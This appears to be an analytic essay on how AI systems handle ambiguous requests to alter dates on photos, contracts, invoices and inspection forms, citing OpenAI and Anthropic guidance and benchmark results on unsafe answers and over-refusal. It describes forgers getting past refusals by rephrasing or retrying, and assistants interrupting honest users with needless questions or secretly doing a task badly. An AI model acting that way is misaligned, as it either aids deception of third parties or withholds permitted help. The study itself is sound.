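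In one of OpenAI's examples, which is close to fabrication, a user asks how to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. The model should decline to help with the signature but offer other ways to advance the claim, such as appealing the insurer's decision or contacting the hospital's billing department. Copying a doctor's signature for an insurer is plainly forgery, but changing a date often isn't, so the example would settle how to handle the contract request only if the assistant knew that the parties had signed on 9 April.

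OpenAI revised the document on 18 August 2026. The main changes listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern teenagers, false or unsupported premises, and the limits of what a model can do. Ambiguous intent isn't listed, although the list also includes unspecified small edits.

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and choose the reply that is best for the group as a whole. Its example is a question about which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when mixed. Claude should answer because most of the 1,000 are curious or want to stay safe, and the information is easy to find. It should hesitate if the message asks for step-by-step instructions for making the gas.

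An assistant's reply to a message is a policy for everyone who might plausibly send it. Anthropic says Claude should decline some tasks even if only one user in a million would do harm with them, because they are so dangerous, while other tasks are fine even if most users mean badly, because they can do little damage. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, weighing the two possible mistakes justifies declining only if wrongly helping does at least 999 times as much harm as wrongly refusing. Few false dates would do that much harm, but one on a safety inspection might.

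The policy covers everyone who sends the same message in the same setting, so a request with an added sentence comes from a different group of people. Those who write "Please date these 26 forms from the inspector's logbook, which I've attached" probably include fewer fabricators than those who write only "Please date these 26 forms." Anthropic says Claude usually can't verify such claims, but that they can still make a harmless reading more or less likely. If a claim turns out to be false, some of the responsibility also shifts to the person who made it.

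A business that builds a product on Claude can supply context too. It might say that its users are archivists cataloguing scanned prints, which would make a request for a 1974 date ordinary. A user can also supply context that counts against the request. In Anthropic's example, someone asks how to whittle a knife so that he can kill his sister. Claude should refuse, and may stay wary even if he then says he was joking. Someone who asks for a March signing date "so payroll doesn't notice" gives Claude the same kind of reason to refuse.

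Anthropic also wants Claude to weigh how severe and reversible a harm would be, how many people it would affect and how directly Claude would cause it. Anthropic regards direct harm as generally worse than harm that someone else does with Claude's help, just as a locksmith who breaks into a house is more to blame than one who teaches a lockpicking class to a burglar. An assistant that edits a date is somewhere between the two, because it makes the false document itself but the requester decides whether to show it to anybody.

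The two companies' approaches could lead to different replies to the fire-door request. Under OpenAI's rule about best intentions, read alone, the assistant would fill in the dates, since the requester may be copying a logbook. Under Anthropic's exercise, it would first consider how many of the 1,000 people have a logbook, and what happens in a fire if the others don't. Both companies, however, warn against unnecessary questions. Anthropic says Claude is annoying when it asks too many clarifying questions on simple tasks or misjudges a request because of its "superficial features".

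### Two tests of how models handle ambiguity

*OpenSafeIntent* tests what models do, which neither document shows. Each set of prompts has a benign version, a malicious version, an ambiguous version that could come from either kind of user, and four rewordings of the ambiguous version. An AI model graded each answer for harm and for helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 1. The resulting score, which the researchers call utility, was zero for any unsafe answer, however helpful.

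| Model | All three versions | Ambiguous version | Lower of benign and ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Average of all 20 models | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

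Scores in the first column are lower because a model can often do little to help safely with a malicious request. The top two rankings need some caution because GPT-5.4 also wrote the prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded the answers.

A second measure counts a model as safe on a set only if its answers to all three versions are safe. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had similar average safety, but GPT-5.4 did better on this measure because its unsafe answers were concentrated in fewer sets.

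Small changes in wording often affected whether models answered safely. Across five wordings of each ambiguous prompt, models gave only safe answers 53% of the time, only unsafe answers 21% of the time, and a mixture 25% of the time. If the same is true of timestamp requests, a forger could get past a refusal by rephrasing, and an honest person could be refused because of how they worded the request.

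When models answered an ambiguous request directly, 52% of the answers were unsafe, as were 58% of the answers that kept to generalities. The figure fell to 19% when models turned the request into a safer task and helped with that. This favours offering a requester a different way to reach an honest goal, although models may have done this mostly with requests that were easier to make safe. The true rates may also be higher, because human annotators who checked a sample of the grades rated answers to ambiguous prompts as more harmful than the grading model did, by an average of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 3.

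Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, look for the requests on which a particular model is least predictable. Their method, called dynamic boundary evaluation, repeats each prompt up to 40 times and searches for prompts that the model handles correctly about half the time. It covers four skills, including refusing harmful requests and not refusing harmless ones. The chance that a model passes an item depends on the difference between the model's ability θ and the item's difficulty β:

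P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

When the two are equal, the chance is 50%. When ability is one unit higher, it is 73%. Prompts near 50% are the most informative, because a prompt that every model passes can't show which model is better.

These boundary prompts also show where a model has no settled policy. If an assistant agrees to a backdating request half the time, someone who tries three times has an 87.5% chance of at least one yes, provided the attempts are independent. An honest user who accepts a first refusal has a 50% chance.

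Neither test has a category for requests to change dates or documents. *OpenSafeIntent* covers related cases, including fraud, evasion of detection and tasks where the user supplies content to alter, but its results don't give an error rate for timestamps. It also allows only one reply to each prompt, so it can't measure whether a clarifying question leads to a better outcome. To avoid rewarding guesses, a test for timestamp requests would need to allow a second turn and accept a question as a good reply when the first message doesn't make the purpose clear.

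### Asking how the requester knows the date

An assistant with access to the files should look at them before asking anything. If the Florida photographs contain GPS times, the assistant can work out the six-hour difference itself. If a photograph stamped 10 PM shows the deer in daylight, that is some evidence that the timestamp is wrong. For a low-risk request like this, the assistant should make the change and say what it did, for example "I moved all 212 capture times back six hours."

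If the contract doesn't show whether the user is correcting the date or falsifying it, the assistant can ask, "How do you know it was signed on 28 March?" Someone correcting a date has usually worked it out from something. Asking "Do you have an email from 28 March?" would tell a fabricator what evidence the assistant would accept, while the open question makes him come up with an answer himself.

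A fabricator may well give a good answer. On the figures used for the invoice, 92 honest people and between three and four fabricators would do so, which lowers the chance of fabrication only from 6% to about 4%. About four people would fail to answer, and slightly more than half of them would be fabricators. A poor answer is therefore more informative than a good one, but it would still be wrong to assume fabrication, because honest people lose emails and forget how they know things.

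An answer is harder to fake when the assistant can check it. If the requester says that a camera was on Central European Time, the assistant can check whether the other pictures in the album fit that claim. An attached email is better evidence than a description of one, though the requester could have altered the email. A copy that the assistant retrieves from the company's mail server is better still, because the requester probably can't edit it.

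### Asking who will rely on the date

Asking "Who is this for?" mostly helps the assistant judge how much harm a false date could do. Two men may be equally unsure that an old photograph dates from 1974, but one wants it for his daughter's birthday album and the other wants it for a buyer. The assistant can reasonably accept a guess from the first, especially if the caption says "about 1974", but not from the second.

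The question is poor at separating honest from dishonest requests. An employee who signed on 28 March and one who signed on 9 April could both truthfully answer "payroll, for my bonus." It is also very easy to answer falsely, and the assistant cannot check an answer like "just for my own records." It does catch people who answer candidly, and a short explanation that payroll will read the date as the day of signing may be enough to change their request.

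The assistant doesn't need to ask both questions every time. If it already knows that an invoice is for a client, it only needs to ask about the date. If a request comes with good evidence for the date, it matters less who the reader is.

### Keeping the originals

An assistant can edit a copy and save a list of the old and new values. For any action with lasting effects, OpenAI recommends that models prefer changes that are easy to reverse, back things up before irreversible steps, and document what they did and how to undo it.

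The list mainly protects against honest mistakes. If the photographer adds six hours instead of subtracting them, he can use it to restore the original times without remembering what he did. For an honest user, keeping the list has little downside beyond the disk space it uses, so the assistant can do it by default without asking.

Offering to edit a copy, keep the original and list the changes gives only limited protection against deception. A fabricator can accept the offer, delete the original and send the edited copy to his employer, who has no way of knowing that a list exists. Accepting is therefore weak evidence of honesty. Refusing may be slightly stronger evidence of dishonesty, but someone with 400 large photographs may not want two of each. The record is more useful when it is kept somewhere the requester can't quietly remove it, such as a company's document system with its own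 version history.

### Offering a dated note, or declining

A dated note puts the explanation where the reader will see it. The contract could say "Signed 9 April; terms agreed 28 March", on the same principle as an auditor's late sign-off. The assistant can offer this without deciding whether the requester is honest. It can say that it will show both dates so that nobody mistakes one for the other.

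On the invoice figures, offering a note instead of changing the date can work better than every other reply. If the note is useless to fabricators and an honest person's loss from getting it is 0.3, the total loss per 100 requests is about 28 when 6 are fabrication and about 7 when 76 are. Both are lower than the losses from helping, asking or declining, so the assistant wouldn't need to know the base rate. But if a third of the fabricators accept the note and then delete it, the losses rise to about 48 and 260, and the advantage disappears. The offer works best when the finished file goes straight to its reader or into a system that the requester doesn't control.

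A note is also the wrong remedy for many repairs. The Florida album doesn't need 212 captions explaining time zones.

Declining makes sense when the requester has said that the date is false and that somebody will rely on it, or when the possible harm is too great to rely on an unsupported claim. The assistant learns nothing more about the requester by declining, and the requester may try again with a better story. How the assistant declines still matters to the honest people who make the same request. Anthropic wants Claude to say openly that it isn't helping, rather than do the job badly while pretending to try. Anthropic also suggests a tone that acknowledges the person is probably not malicious. An assistant might say that it can't put inspection dates on forms without a record of the inspections, and offer to prepare blank forms or transcribe a logbook.

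### Objections to asking at all

If one request in 200 is fabrication and the assistant questions everyone, it interrupts 199 honest people for each fabricator, and on the earlier figures more than half of the fabricators get past the question anyway. This is a good argument against questioning everyone, but a weaker one against questioning the few people whose intent is unclear from their files and whose request could do serious harm if the date is false. Even then, the assistant may question the same people repeatedly. An accountant who closes a client's books every month shouldn't have to explain herself each time, and her firm could prevent this by telling the assistant once how it handles invoices and where it keeps the supporting emails.

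People also have a right to edit their own files, and most requests, such as changing the date on a diary entry, concern nobody else. But owning a file doesn't give someone the right to mislead the person who receives it. A contract belongs to two parties, and a company that pays a bonus under it relies on its date. The date on a photograph of a damaged car may concern only the driver until he sends it to an insurer. This is another reason for an assistant to ask who will read the file in doubtful cases, and to redate ordinary photo albums without questioning the user.

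The third objection is that ExifTool, Lightroom and many other programs already change dates without requiring a reason, so a refusal may only send a fabricator elsewhere. This weakens the case for refusing. If nine in ten refused fabricators find another tool, a refusal prevents only a tenth of the harm. For the invoice, a harm of 10 then counts as 1, so at a 6% chance of fabrication the assistant should help without asking. But the other tools also make a wrongful refusal less harmful, because honest people can use them too.

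ExifTool receives a command to subtract six hours, but an assistant may also be told that the boss mustn't find out. If it ignored that, it would be helping with a deception the requester has described. An assistant can also do more than a date editor. Someone using a date editor on the fire-door forms would still have to decide what each form should say, whereas an assistant could write all 26 inspection reports, including plausible faults and repairs. Its refusal would therefore remove help that a date editor can't replace.
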